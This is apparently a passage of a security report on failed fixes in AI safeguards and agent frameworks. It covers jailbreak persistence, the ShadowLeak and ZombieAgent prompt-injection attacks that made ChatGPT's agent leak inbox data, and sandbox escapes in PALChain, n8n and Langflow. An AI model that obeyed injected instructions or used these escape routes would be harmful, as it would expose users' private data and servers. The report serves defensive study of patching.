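At a refusal rate of 59%, two attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of success. At 91.5%, two attempts would give a 16% chance, and ten would give 59%. These figures assume independent attempts, but real ones aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals and some requests are harder to get answered than others. OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model and may suspend the accounts of users who keep trying. These outer layers matter a great deal because better training alone only makes attackers try more times.

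OpenAI no longer presents its safeguards as a way to eliminate jailbreaks. The GPT-5.6 system card calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and states the aim of making attackers spend considerable time and effort. By that standard, a patch can succeed even if another jailbreak appears the next week. If a model must never help with an attack, every patch on the systems AISI had tested by December 2025 fell short. The same ambiguity about what a fix must achieve made Jackson's failed fixes hard to count, but Jackson's maintainers published an advisory for each gadget. AI providers rarely publish a list of jailbreaks with the date and scope of each fix, so nobody can calculate a deficiency rate for jailbreak fixes. In a September 2025 post listed on UK AISI's blog, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

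### Links that leak data from ChatGPT

When a prompt injection makes an assistant leak private data, the provider can retrain the model and also use ordinary code to restrict how the assistant sends data out. Links are an obvious route for leaks, because opening a web address or loading an image contacts a server that somebody else may control, and the address itself can contain the data.

OpenAI began restricting this route in December 2023, when the web version of ChatGPT started checking image URLs before displaying the images. The iPhone app didn't have the check at first, so the initial fix missed a code path.

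Such leaks became more serious once ChatGPT could browse the web on its own and read a user's email. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported a flaw called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions. If the user later asked the agent to work with their inbox, the agent could read the instructions and send private data to the attacker. Radware (2025) stressed that the user didn't have to click on anything and that the data left from OpenAI's servers, where neither the user nor their employer would notice.

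Accounts of the fix give slightly different dates. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates it to early August, while CIO Influence (2025) reports that OpenAI notified Radware of it on 3 September. Both may be right, since a company can change its own servers weeks before telling anyone.

The fix blocked ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to URLs. According to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* (2026), ChatGPT would now open a link only exactly as it had received it, even if told to add something.

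Radware reported a bypass on 26 September, little more than three weeks after OpenAI told it about the fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that an attacker could still get data out without having ChatGPT alter any link. The fix only controlled what ChatGPT could write into an address. An outsider could still influence which addresses ChatGPT opened, and that choice can also convey information.

It is reasonable to call this a failed first fix, because its purpose was to keep an outsider from extracting a user's private data, and that was still possible. One could argue that the fix succeeded if OpenAI meant only to stop ChatGPT from editing links, but an edited link is harmless in itself.

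Radware also found a missed code path in a related protection. OpenAI had tried to keep ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations, separate from connected accounts such as email. Once a conversation had used a connected account, it could no longer use the memory. But a conversation could still use the memory first and then a connected account, and Radware used this to make an attack persist across conversations.

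Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the bypass within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware (2026) announced the bypass on 8 January. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links that came from emails, except some that were already well known.

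The second fix is closer to an allowlist. It depends on where a link came from, which an attacker can't change by finding a new way to encode data. It also makes the assistant less useful for dealing with email, because the assistant can't follow unfamiliar links in messages. A structural fix would go further and deny all outside connections to any agent that handles both private data and text from strangers. Many people use these assistants because they handle both, which probably explains why OpenAI has restricted links step by step instead.

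OpenAI can deliver such fixes to everyone at once because ChatGPT runs on the company's servers. But outsiders can't compare the old code with the new or test an earlier version. They also can't easily tell how much of a restriction the model has learned and how much ordinary code enforces. The difference matters because a new prompt might overcome a learned restriction but not one enforced by code.

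## The first agent frameworks and their failed fixes, 2023–2026

Outsiders can follow fixes to open-source agent frameworks much more closely, because the old and new code are public. LangChain, one of the first widely used frameworks, has an unusually clear record of failed fixes. The record starts with a component that does arithmetic.

### Why frameworks ran the model's code

The language models of 2023 often got calculations wrong, but they could write short programs that got them right. A technique called program-aided language models (PAL) has the model turn a question into Python code, which a Python interpreter runs to get the answer. LangChain's version, PALChain, sent the user's question to a model, ran the code the model wrote and returned the result.

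PALChain ran this code with the application's own permissions. A sandbox, an environment isolated from the application's files, passwords and network, would have been safer, but developers would have had to set one up before trying their first example. Palo Alto Networks demonstrated the danger by telling the model to run a system command instead of solving a maths problem. The model wrote the code, and PALChain ran it on the server.

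In older software, an attacker usually needs a bug to get from a text box to an interpreter, but PALChain connected the two by design. It ran whatever the model wrote as code, so prompt injection could change what code ran. In July 2023, LangChain's developers warned that a model could produce malicious code because of prompt injection, or harmful code by mistake (LangChain, 2023).

### Four CVEs for PALChain

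CVE-2023-36258, published on 3 July 2023, describes a vulnerability that let attackers run hostile code through PALChain. The maintainers' first fix checked the code the model generated before running it, and rejected import statements, which load other Python modules, and calls to four functions that can run commands or further code.

Vulnerability databases list different releases as the fix for the flaw. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package* (2023) gives version 0.0.236, while GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) gives 0.0.247. According to Safety, a company that tracks vulnerabilities in Python packages, LangChain removed PALChain from its main package in 0.0.247, so 0.0.236 probably added the check.

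The removal was part of a larger move of components with CVEs into a separate area for experimental code. LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase copied PALChain and the other components there on 21 July, describing the change as "Zero changes to functionality" in *remove CVEs (#8092)* (Chase, 2023). Ten days later, LangChain announced the new package, langchain_experimental, in a post headed "Goodbye CVEs".

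The move protected people who had installed LangChain without needing these components. Anyone who needed PALChain had to install the experimental package, which contained the same code. The move also makes failed fixes harder to count, because databases list the first CVE under one package and the next three under another. A search for repeated flaws within a single package would miss the first failed fix.

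Palo Alto Networks reported that failure to LangChain on 1 September 2023. The blocklist omitted a built-in Python function that loads a module without an import statement. LangChain put a warning on the experimental package's download page the next day and later added more functions to the blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), published on 9 October, describes the flaw as a bypass of the July fix.

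The longer list still covered only the names of dangerous functions, but Python code can also reach those functions through the attributes of ordinary objects, a method attackers also use to escape template engines. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight attributes that the October fix did not block. The maintainers responded in February 2024 by adding a separate blocklist for attributes.

NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* attributes a fourth flaw to the incomplete February fix and describes it as access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step". In June 2024 the maintainers changed their approach and added that step. PALChain now won't start unless the developer sets an option called `allow_dangerous_code`. The blocklists of six functions and nine attributes remain, but LangChain warns in the documentation published with the code that they "will not deter sophisticated attackers"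 and are no replacement for a sandbox.

Once a developer accepts the opt-in, hostile code is as dangerous as before. The opt-in is neither an allowlist nor a structural fix. A structural fix would run the code in isolation, which LangChain leaves to the developer. The series of failed fixes ended mainly because the maintainers stopped promising that PALChain could keep hostile code out. They did this 349 days after the first CVE, and could probably have done it at the start, since nobody has a practical way to list every harmful Python program.

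A different LangChain flaw from the same period was easier to fix. In October 2023, Palo Alto Networks found that a component for reading websites would follow links to a company's internal network. LangChain added an allowlist of domains, which was practical because developers can usually name the websites an application should read.

Palo Alto Networks describes every version of LangChain Experimental before 0.0.306 as vulnerable to the PALChain bypass it reported. That number almost certainly belongs to the main LangChain package, because LangChain Experimental had only reached 0.0.52 when the maintainers fixed the next bypass. A scanner that used 0.0.306 as the cutoff for LangChain Experimental would report patched copies as vulnerable.

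### The same mistake in other evaluators

LangChain added another component with a similar flaw while the maintainers were still repairing PALChain. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) dates this component, LLMSymbolicMathChain, to 5 October 2023, about a month after Palo Alto Networks' report. The component passed text to a mathematics library function that used `eval`, one of the four functions that PALChain's check had blocked from the beginning. The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2024-46946, is a variant because nobody had claimed that the fixes to PALChain would protect a separate component.

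LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents and data, included a tool that answered questions about tables by running Python code the model had written. The maintainers restricted that code after CVE-2023-39662. The public record for CVE-2024-3098, from April 2024, describes that flaw as a bypass of the earlier fix.

The evidence on smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is less clear. Its agents write their actions as Python code, which the library runs by default in its own restricted interpreter. In 2025, researchers found one way to escape the interpreter (CVE-2025-5120) and later another, which used Python's special attributes (CVE-2025-9959). The record for the later flaw lists incomplete validation as the cause but doesn't link the two flaws, so the second may be a variant that the first fix was never meant to cover.

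### LangGraph's saved state

Agents also need to save their work, because an agent may wait overnight for a person to approve a payment, or its server may restart halfway through a task. LangGraph, a LangChain library for building long-running agents, therefore saves copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints. A serializer saves the agent's objects and later rebuilds them, and rebuilding them carries the same risk as deserialization in Java.

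LangGraph's default serializer normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) explains that it fell back to JSON if the text contained certain invalid characters. Loading the JSON version could run an attacker's code. Someone who could only send text to an agent might therefore have been able to make the serializer use the unsafe format.

The maintainers fixed this in version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, they added an allowlist of classes that the serializer could instantiate from JSON data, and deprecated saving in JSON. That left msgpack as the recommended format, but the serializer could also instantiate classes named in msgpack data, and the new allowlist didn't apply to that format.

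This became CVE-2026-28277 in March 2026. The maintainers' notice, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), lists LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version. That version offers an allowlist for msgpack, but by default the serializer still creates objects of types that aren't on the list and only logs a warning. Developers have to turn on strict mode to block them, so upgrading alone isn't enough, as with XStream's optional allowlist.

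Strict mode has one advantage over older allowlists such as WebLogic's, which administrators have to compile themselves. LangGraph can usually work out the allowlist from the data types that developers already declare for an agent's state. But some storage components don't support this automatic list, and LangGraph may skip enforcement with those.

In June 2026 the maintainers had to fix the JSON format again. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) shows that CVE-2026-48775 affected every release of the checkpoint library before 4.1.1, including those with the 2025 allowlist. Loading JSON could still create objects the application didn't expect, and possibly run code. The fix removed ways of rebuilding objects that LangGraph no longer used when writing new checkpoints. The maintainers had kept them so that users could open old checkpoints.

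Neither 2026 notice describes the November 2025 fix as incomplete. The msgpack flaw is best treated as a similar flaw, because the earlier fix was announced for JSON. The JSON flaw is probably a failed first fix, since the serializer could still run code from that format after the release meant to prevent this. However, both 2026 flaws require an attacker to alter stored checkpoints, which usually means having already broken into the database. The maintainers knew of no attacks. If the 2025 fix was meant only to protect agents from hostile text, it may have worked.

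### LangChain's own objects

LangChain's core library, langchain-core, can save objects such as messages and prompts. It marks each saved object with a reserved key, and when the loading function finds that key, it rebuilds an object instead of returning plain data. Ordinary data can contain the same key by chance or because an attacker put it there. The saving function should have escaped such data by marking it as plain, but it didn't.

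The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in December 2025. The loading function already refused classes from outside LangChain's packages, but an attacker could still use it to read passwords and keys from the application's environment, or to create LangChain objects that contacted other computers. The maintainers' notice in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) lists extra fields attached to a model's reply as the most common attack route. An attacker can influence these fields through prompt injection, and some of LangChain's streaming functions save and reload them automatically.

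The fix was much broader than a blocklist. It escaped the data properly, limited which classes the loading function would create objects from by default, and stopped it from reading secrets unless the developer allowed it. The notice listed a dozen affected uses, including two older streaming functions and a component that stores chat history.

Those three features were still vulnerable in May 2026. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-44843, records that they could call the loading function with a setting that permitted every class LangChain trusted, which overrode the narrower default. This was a missed code path. The same release also closed a way to avoid the escaping, which was a narrow check. The December fix was a failed first fix because an attacker's data could still turn into a LangChain object when an application saved and reloaded it, although LangChain didn't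 call the fix incomplete. The maintainers have since deprecated the three features.

LangChain was more direct about the incomplete fix to its prompt templates, which can contain gaps for a program to fill. CVE-2025-65106 let anyone who could write a template read the internal properties of the objects used to fill it. Yurtsev (2025) tightened the checks on 19 November in *fix(core): fix validation for input variables in f-string templates*. In April 2026, OSV's notice *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) called LangChain's validation "incomplete in two respects". Two kinds of template had skipped the check, and the check had missed expressions nested inside formatting instructions. Python's string formatting had also caused the trouble in Jinja2's sandbox. The practical risk was lower here, because most applications don't let strangers write templates, and those that do often fill them with plain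 text and numbers.

Developers also share templates through LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring agents. A shared prompt can include saved LangChain objects and settings for the model, such as the address of the server that runs it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) explains that the LangSmith SDK, the library that downloads these prompts, treated a prompt from a stranger's account like one from the developer's own organisation. A hostile prompt could therefore redirect an application's requests to an outsider's server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-45134* also lists two LangChain packages as affected.

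The December 2025 notice had already listed loading untrusted prompts from LangChain's hub as an affected use. But better escaping couldn't fix the LangSmith flaw, which concerned whose prompts an application should trust. LangSmith is a related product and the flaw is similar, but LangChain didn't present it as a failed fix.

### Acknowledged failures and similar flaws

The table counts days between public notices, except for prompt templates, where the count starts on the day Yurtsev's fix was merged.

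| Earlier flaw | Later flaw | Days | Cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALChain, CVE-2023-36258 | CVE-2023-44467 | 98 | Narrow check | Acknowledged failed fix |
| PALChain, CVE-2023-44467 | CVE-2024-27444 | 140 | Narrow check | Acknowledged failed fix |
| PALChain, CVE-2024-27444 | CVE-2024-38459 | 111 | No opt-in for a check that couldn't be complete | Acknowledged failed fix |
| Prompt templates, CVE-2025-65106 | CVE-2026-40087 | 140 | Missed code path and narrow check | Validation acknowledged as incomplete |
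| langchain-core, CVE-2025-68664 | CVE-2026-44843 | 136 | Missed code path and narrow check | Failed fix, not acknowledged |
| LangGraph JSON, CVE-2025-64439 | CVE-2026-48775 | 221 | Probably a narrow check | Probably a failed fix, not acknowledged |
| LangGraph JSON, CVE-2025-64439 | CVE-2026-28277 | 118 | Allowlist covered only JSON | Similar flaw |
| langchain-core, CVE-2025-68664 | LangSmith, CVE-2026-45134 | 141 | Outside prompts treated as trusted | Similar flaw |

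A search of CVE descriptions for "bypass" or "incomplete" would find the PALChain failures and the one in prompt templates, but not those in langchain-core or LangGraph. A study that followed each fix for only 90 days would have missed all six failed or probably failed fixes in the table, because the next notice came more than 90 days after each fix.

### How the model changes an old flaw

Most of the programming mistakes in these frameworks were familiar from Java and older Python software, but hostile input could reach them in a new way. In an ordinary web application, a developer can check each request as it arrives and then treat the program's own data as safe. With CVE-2025-68664, hostile text in a web page could pass through the model and come out in a field of its reply that no user could edit. An application that checked every user's request could still save the attacker's data and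 later load it as trusted data.

Models also make attacks on code evaluators easier to write, because the attacker can describe the goal in ordinary language and let the model produce working Python. The same request may yield different code each time, so replaying one prompt is a poor way to retest such a fix. The attack may fail only because the model happened to write something harmless. Maintainers can test the fix more reliably by giving hostile code directly to the check.

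But attackers could exploit some flaws mainly by routes other than the model. The attacks on LangGraph's checkpoints in 2026 needed access to stored data, the LangSmith attack used a shared prompt, and CVE-2026-44843 exposed applications that accepted structured data from users without checking it. A reviewer who knew nothing about prompt injection could have found all of these in an ordinary review of how the software loads saved objects.

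## n8n and Langflow, 2025–2026

Unlike LangChain, which is a library for programmers, n8n and Langflow let users build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. In n8n, each box is a step in a workflow, such as receiving an email, asking a language model to classify it, or adding a row to a database. In Langflow, each box is a component of an agent. Both tools run their users' code on the server by design. n8n evaluates short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, that users type into a step's settings, and Langflow runs the Python code that makes up each component.

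These servers are attractive targets because they hold the passwords and keys for every service they connect. Cohen (2026) explains in *n8n Sandbox Escape* that an attacker who can run a command on an n8n server can also read the key that decrypts all the stored credentials. Eilon Cohen works for Pillar Security, which found several of the flaws below.

Most of the n8n flaws require an account that can edit workflows. Users with such accounts aren't supposed to control the server or read their colleagues' credentials, even if the organisation trusts them. They may also import a stranger's workflow that contains a hostile expression. On n8n's own cloud service, many customers share the same infrastructure. In a test there, Pillar reached internal services from an ordinary account, although n8n had blocked some of the ways to go further.

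### How n8n filtered expressions

A typical n8n expression takes an email address from the previous step and converts it to lower case. Until the summer of 2026, n8n ran expressions in its main process by default, alongside the code that handles credentials, and relied on a filter to keep expressions from reaching anything dangerous.

The filter first turned each expression into a syntax tree, with a node for each element of the code, such as a name or function call. A compiler then rewrote free-standing names so that they referred to the workflow's data and not to the server's own objects. This mattered most for `process`, which can give code access to the operating system. Other checks compared property names with a blocklist, which included names that lead from an ordinary object to a function for compiling new code. If an expression computed a property name at runtime, the filter added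 code to check the name then.

This design needed a complete blocklist of names. It also had to check every form in which JavaScript code can use a name, because a check for one form doesn't catch the others. JavaScript has many such forms, including some that programmers rarely use.

### Eleven escapes in nine months

The table lists the escapes from this filter. It gives the date each was published, except for Pillar's two escapes, where it gives the date Pillar reported each one to n8n.

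| Date | Escape | Wrong assumption | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | The place where expressions ran was separate enough from the server's own objects | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| 21 December 2025 | Pillar's first | Code writes property names only in the notations the filter knows | Patch of 23 December |
| 24 December 2025 | Pillar's second | Code can reach a property only by property notation | 2.4.0, January 2026 |
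| 27 January 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | A name standing alone can't refer to an object's property | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| 4 February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | A property name is always text, because the source code declares it as text | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | The compiler knows every position in which a name can appear | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| 22 July 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | The run-time check catches every forbidden name that an expression works out | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
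| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | Names in a short form of function don't need rewriting | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| By September 2026 | CVE-2026-85169 | A placeholder's name always refers to a value that the workflow supplied | 1.123.73, 2.35.4, 2.36.2 |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86076 | An expression can't replace the function that checks it | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86083 | Built-in functions keep working as they did when the server started | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

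GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) describes the first flaw only in general terms, as expressions running in a context that n8n had not isolated well enough. Two days after its publication, Pillar reported another escape. The filter's blocklist already contained the property that Pillar used, but Pillar wrote the name in a notation that the filter didn't check. n8n acknowledged the report within hours and on 23 December deployed a patch that made the filter check that notation.

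On 24 December, Pillar reached the same property by passing its name to a built-in function, which worked because the filter did not check text inside function arguments. A longer blocklist would not have stopped either escape, since the property's name was already on the list both times. Pillar sent n8n a broader fix on 25 December, and n8n confirmed the bypass on 30 December.

Version 2.4.0 followed in January with nine security fixes, some for bypasses that other researchers had reported. When Pillar published its findings on 4 February, Cohen wrote that this version dealt with "the architectural issue, not just the symptom", and advised users to install it or a later version. But JFrog had already published another escape that affected 2.4.0, and Endor Labs, also a security company, published one more on the same day as Pillar. Three days later, Pillar found a way around all nine fixes.

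Users who followed the advice to install 2.4.0 therefore remained vulnerable. n8n's *Security Advisory* lists 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 as the fixed versions, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) omits 2.4.5 and lists every 2.x version before 2.5.2 as affected. A scanner that relied on GitLab's list would wrongly flag a server running 2.4.5 as vulnerable.

### Old syntax and undeclared types

JFrog's escape depended on a deprecated JavaScript statement that lets code refer to an object's properties as if they were ordinary variables. The filter blocked a dangerous property when code accessed it through an object, but not when the property's name appeared alone. JFrog researcher Nehorai suggests in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (2026) that n8n's developers may have overlooked the statement because programmers have long been told to avoid it.

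The flaw that Endor Labs described was in the function that compared names with the blocklist. n8n's developers write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which they can declare what type of value a function accepts. They had declared that this function accepts text, but TypeScript checks such declarations only when it compiles the developers' own code, then removes them. *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n* (Staicu, 2026) shows that an expression could supply another type of value, which matched nothing on the blocklist and which JavaScript later converted to the forbidden name. The fix was to check the type while the program runs.

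n8n versions 1.123.17 and 2.4.5 fixed both the flaw JFrog found and the one Endor Labs found. The two flaws were separate, and both had remained after the repairs of December and early January. Endor Labs therefore did not bypass a failed fix for JFrog's flaw, though the order of the table could suggest that.

n8n also lets users write longer programs in Python, with a similar filter. Nehorai escaped from that one too (CVE-2026-0863), partly through string formatting, as with Jinja2's sandbox. The escape also needed a feature that Python's developers added in version 3.10, when they made certain error messages carry a reference to the object that caused the error. A filter of this type can therefore become incomplete when the language changes, even if nobody touches the filter.

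The Python flaw was less severe than the JavaScript one, scoring 8.5 out of 10 against 9.9. In n8n's recommended setup, Python code runs in a separate container, unlike JavaScript expressions, so an attacker who escapes the Python filter still needs another flaw to reach the main server.

### A gap in the compiler

Pillar's escape of 7 February exploited a gap in the compiler that rewrites names, which runs before the checks that n8n had strengthened in 2.4.0. The compiler decided whether to rewrite a name based on the type of syntax-tree node that contained it. It handled more than 130 node types but omitted one, and left names in that position unchanged. An expression could use that position to get the server's real `process` object. *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n* (Cohen, 2026) explains that TypeScript's own check for missing cases did not detect the omission.

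Cohen describes the fixes in 2.4.0 as "correct for the bypasses they addressed", but they were irrelevant to this one. n8n's patch of 25 February blocked `process` and several similar names at a later stage and improved the analysis of names.

In July, the security company Security Joes looked for a way around that patch. It found one on 14 July and reported it the next day, and n8n released the fix on 22 July, 147 days after the February patch. This time the compiler had an instruction for the type of node involved, a short form of function, but the instruction was to do nothing. In February, more than 100 of the compiler's instructions were of this kind. Each reflected a judgement that names in that position needed no rewriting, so checking the list for missing entries would not have exposed a wrong judgement.

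The July escape also needed a second gap. According to The Hacker News (2026), n8n's property checks still didn't examine a name passed as an argument to a certain built-in function. Pillar had used the same gap with a different function on Christmas Eve, and Cohen's post of 4 February had listed the family of functions that Security Joes used among those the filter had failed to check. Security Joes told The Hacker News that n8n's tests covered neither gap. The Hacker News compared the source code before and after the fix and confirmed the gap in the compiler, but it did not confirm the complete attack.

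Of the series of flaws that followed the 23 December patch, this is the clearest case of a failed first fix. It let the same kind of user reach the same object through the same compiler, and the researchers found it by examining the fix.

### A form that evaluated its answers

Pillar's February report described a flaw that an attacker could exploit without an account. n8n can publish web forms, and some of them repeat what the visitor typed, as in "Thank you, Alice". The server first inserted the visitor's name into the page, then searched the finished page for expressions and evaluated any it found. A visitor who typed an expression instead of a name could therefore run it on the server. Pillar counted more than 50,000 public forms that might be vulnerable.

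By itself, this flaw (CVE-2026-27493) let strangers access only what is normally available to an expression, such as workflow data. Combined with an escape from the filter, it let them take control of the server. Struts had a similar flaw earlier because it evaluated some page attributes twice.

n8n fixed it by deleting the second evaluation. This was a structural fix, and a simple one, because the form didn't need that step in order to display a name. It also protects forms against escapes that nobody has found yet, which fixing the filter alone could not have done.

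### What the September flaws had in common

Earlier escapes got a forbidden name past the checks, but the two published on 8 September interfered with the checking mechanism itself. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026), a copy of the official record, describes how an expression could define something with the same name as the filter's checking function, so that the server called the attacker's version. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes how an expression could replace a standard function that the old evaluator itself used to generate code. Both escapes were possible because the filter ran in the same environment as the code it was supposed to restrain.

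CVE-2026-85169 was in `$fromAI`, a function workflow builders use when they want a model to fill in a value. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* attributes the flaw to a lookup that accepted reserved names and could return one of the server's own objects. The attacker still had to be able to build workflows, so this was not prompt injection. The flaw is better described as a missed code path than a narrow check, because n8n had provided a helper that looked up names without the usual protection.

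The fixes for the September flaws were available before the CVE records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-880)* (2026) listed the fixed versions on 3 September, five days before the records. For CVE-2026-65591, the gap was two weeks. The Centre's *n8n security advisory (AV26-672)* (2026) listed the fixed versions on 8 July, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) is dated 22 July. Attackers could have studied the fix in the meantime.

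### How many of the fixes failed

As with Jackson, the count depends on what each fix was meant to do. Nearly all of n8n's fixes stopped the reported exploit, but all except the latest left people who edit workflows able to run commands on the server, and the latest are only a few months old. It seems fairer to count the earlier fixes as failures, because n8n's notices describe the harm as running commands on the server. In its notices for CVE-2026-25049 and CVE-2026-27577, n8n mentions "additional exploits" found after CVE-2025-68613, which links both flaws to the first without calling the first fix incomplete.

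A count of CVE numbers would miss some of the escapes. The eleven escapes had only eight CVE numbers, because Pillar's two share CVE-2026-25049 with the one from Endor Labs, and the one from Security Joes had no number by 27 July. Someone reading only the advisories would also miss the failed patch of 23 December, because Pillar and n8n disclosed the flaw and its bypass together in February, after a better fix was out. Under a strict definition, that patch might not count as a failed fix, since n8n had not publicly announced that it solved the problem.

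The pace also reflects how much attention n8n was getting. Endor Labs listed ten n8n vulnerabilities disclosed on 4 February alone, and both Pillar and Security Joes had deliberately retested earlier fixes. Few products in the older studies had this many people retesting their patches, so eleven escapes in nine months doesn't mean that n8n's developers were unusually careless. Slow responses weren't the problem either. The developers took two days to produce the 23 December patch, which Pillar then bypassed in one day.

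### Moving expressions into an isolated engine

n8n has since stopped relying on the filter alone. From version 2.35.0, and from 1.123.73 for customers still on the 1.x series, the server by default runs expressions in what n8n's *Expression engine* calls a sandboxed V8 isolate. This is a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. An expression that gets past every check finds itself in an environment where the server's `process` object doesn't exist. Cohen had recommended this approach in February, on the grounds that rewriting code "will always have edge cases".

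Version 2.35.0 came out between 22 July and 3 September 2026, so n8n took seven to nine months from the first CVE to make a structural fix the default. Most of the older Java projects took two to 17 years to adopt an allowlist. n8n's isolated engine was already available as an option, but CVE-2026-65591 worked against the default settings in July because they still used the old engine. XStream's users had also been exposed for years because the safer option was not the default.

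The isolated engine has had at least one vulnerability. Expressions need data from the workflow, so a connection has to carry values between the isolate and the main process. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes how an expression could use this connection to get a reference to one of the main process's built-in objects and alter it. The stated result was a denial of service, meaning the attacker could stop n8n from working. Escapes from the old engine had let attackers run commands, so the isolate seems to have made a mistake less harmful, although a single case is weak evidence.

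It's less clear how well the isolated engine held up against the later flaws. The records for CVE-2026-85169 and CVE-2026-86076 include versions in which it was already the default, and both mention code execution on the server. They don't specify whether the attacks worked against the isolated engine or only on servers whose administrators had kept the old one. CVE-2026-86083 concerned the old engine, which n8n now calls deprecated and plans to remove.

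The workflow editor also still uses the old engine by default. It evaluates expressions in the user's browser to show a preview, without isolation, so people editing workflows depend on the filter. CVE-2026-86076 allowed one user to save a malicious expression that would run in the browser of a colleague who opened the workflow. Since version 2.41.0, administrators have been able to choose an isolated engine for the editor too, which n8n strongly recommends.

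Isolation adds overhead, which may help explain why n8n didn't start with it. The server has to create sandboxes and keep some ready, and n8n limits each one to 128 MiB of memory and each evaluation to five seconds by default. In version 2.43.0, n8n added a setting that evaluates simple expressions directly, without a sandbox. The setting uses an allowlist of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values, and sends everything else to the engine. If n8n had needed only those operations from the beginning, it could have avoided running JavaScript at all. The setting is off by default, and n8n has since added a way to compare its results with the engine's.

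### Langflow's login and its public endpoint

Langflow's first widely exploited flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in an endpoint (a web address where a server accepts one type of request) that checked the code of custom components. The check ran parts of this code, and anyone who could reach the server could submit code to it. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by requiring a login.

Requiring a login was a reasonable fix for an endpoint that only developers use, but Langflow had another endpoint that could run Python. Developers can make a flow public, for example to offer a chatbot to visitors, and the endpoint that starts public flows has to work without a login. That endpoint also ran code that visitors supplied (CVE-2026-33017), so a stranger could again run Python on the server, even though the login requirement on the first endpoint still worked.

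Requiring a login here would have broken public flows. The server has to accept messages from visitors but not code, so it should run only the version of the flow that its owner saved. The maintainers could have found this route in 2025 by listing every endpoint that led to the interpreter and checking who could use each one.

CVE-2026-33017 shows that Langflow's 2025 fix was incomplete if the fix was meant to stop unauthenticated users from running code on the server, because it missed a code path. If the maintainers promised only to protect the code-checking endpoint, CVE-2026-33017 is instead a variant of the earlier vulnerability.

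A fix for another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-68478, similarly missed a route. The flaw let the sender of a request choose where on the server's disk Langflow would write a file. The maintainers restricted file names, but their check did not cover the names sent with uploaded files, so a logged-in user could still write outside the intended folder. A check in the shared code that stores files would have covered both routes.

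### The release without the fix

The first announced fix for CVE-2026-33017 was missing from Langflow 1.8.2, the release that was supposed to include it. The release notes for 1.8.2, the newest version in March 2026, mentioned a fix, and both the NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. But the maintainers' advisory listed the fixed version as 1.9.0, which they had not yet released.

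Two JFrog researchers noticed the contradiction. They couldn't find the patch in the changes in 1.8.2, so they ran the public exploit against it. The attack worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image, a ready-made installation that many companies use. They published the result on 26 March in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026). They also contacted the maintainers, who confirmed that 1.9.0 was the right version and quickly corrected the range in GitHub's database.

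The error was especially serious because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. A day before JFrog's post, users had asked for a Docker image of 1.8.2 so they could upgrade to what they thought was a safe version, and one appeared shortly afterwards. Some probably upgraded and stopped worrying. No official release was safe yet, so JFrog advised people to uninstall Langflow and use a nightly build, a version generated automatically each day and normally used by developers for testing. The exploit failed against the nightly build that JFrog tested.

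It is fair to count this as a failed first fix, even though the maintainers' advisory gave the correct version number all along. Their release notes gave the impression that 1.8.2 was fixed, and most users learn about fixes from release notes or from scanners that read the public databases.

### Why the two tools needed different tests

JFrog's retest needed only a public exploit and a copy of the software, and Langflow's maintainers could have run the same test before publishing version 1.8.2. For n8n, replaying the original attack would not have revealed that the fix was incomplete, because the 23 December patch blocked the notation that Pillar had reported.

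n8n's failures were mostly narrow checks, and its developers had to anticipate every way of expressing an operation in JavaScript. Langflow's were missed code paths and a fix missing from the release. A web application has a limited number of endpoints, and a developer can go through them in an afternoon or two. Langflow's mistakes were therefore easier to prevent with ordinary care, while n8n's developers could have been very careful indeed and still have needed to isolate the evaluator.

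## Command filters and missed code paths in agents, 2025–2026

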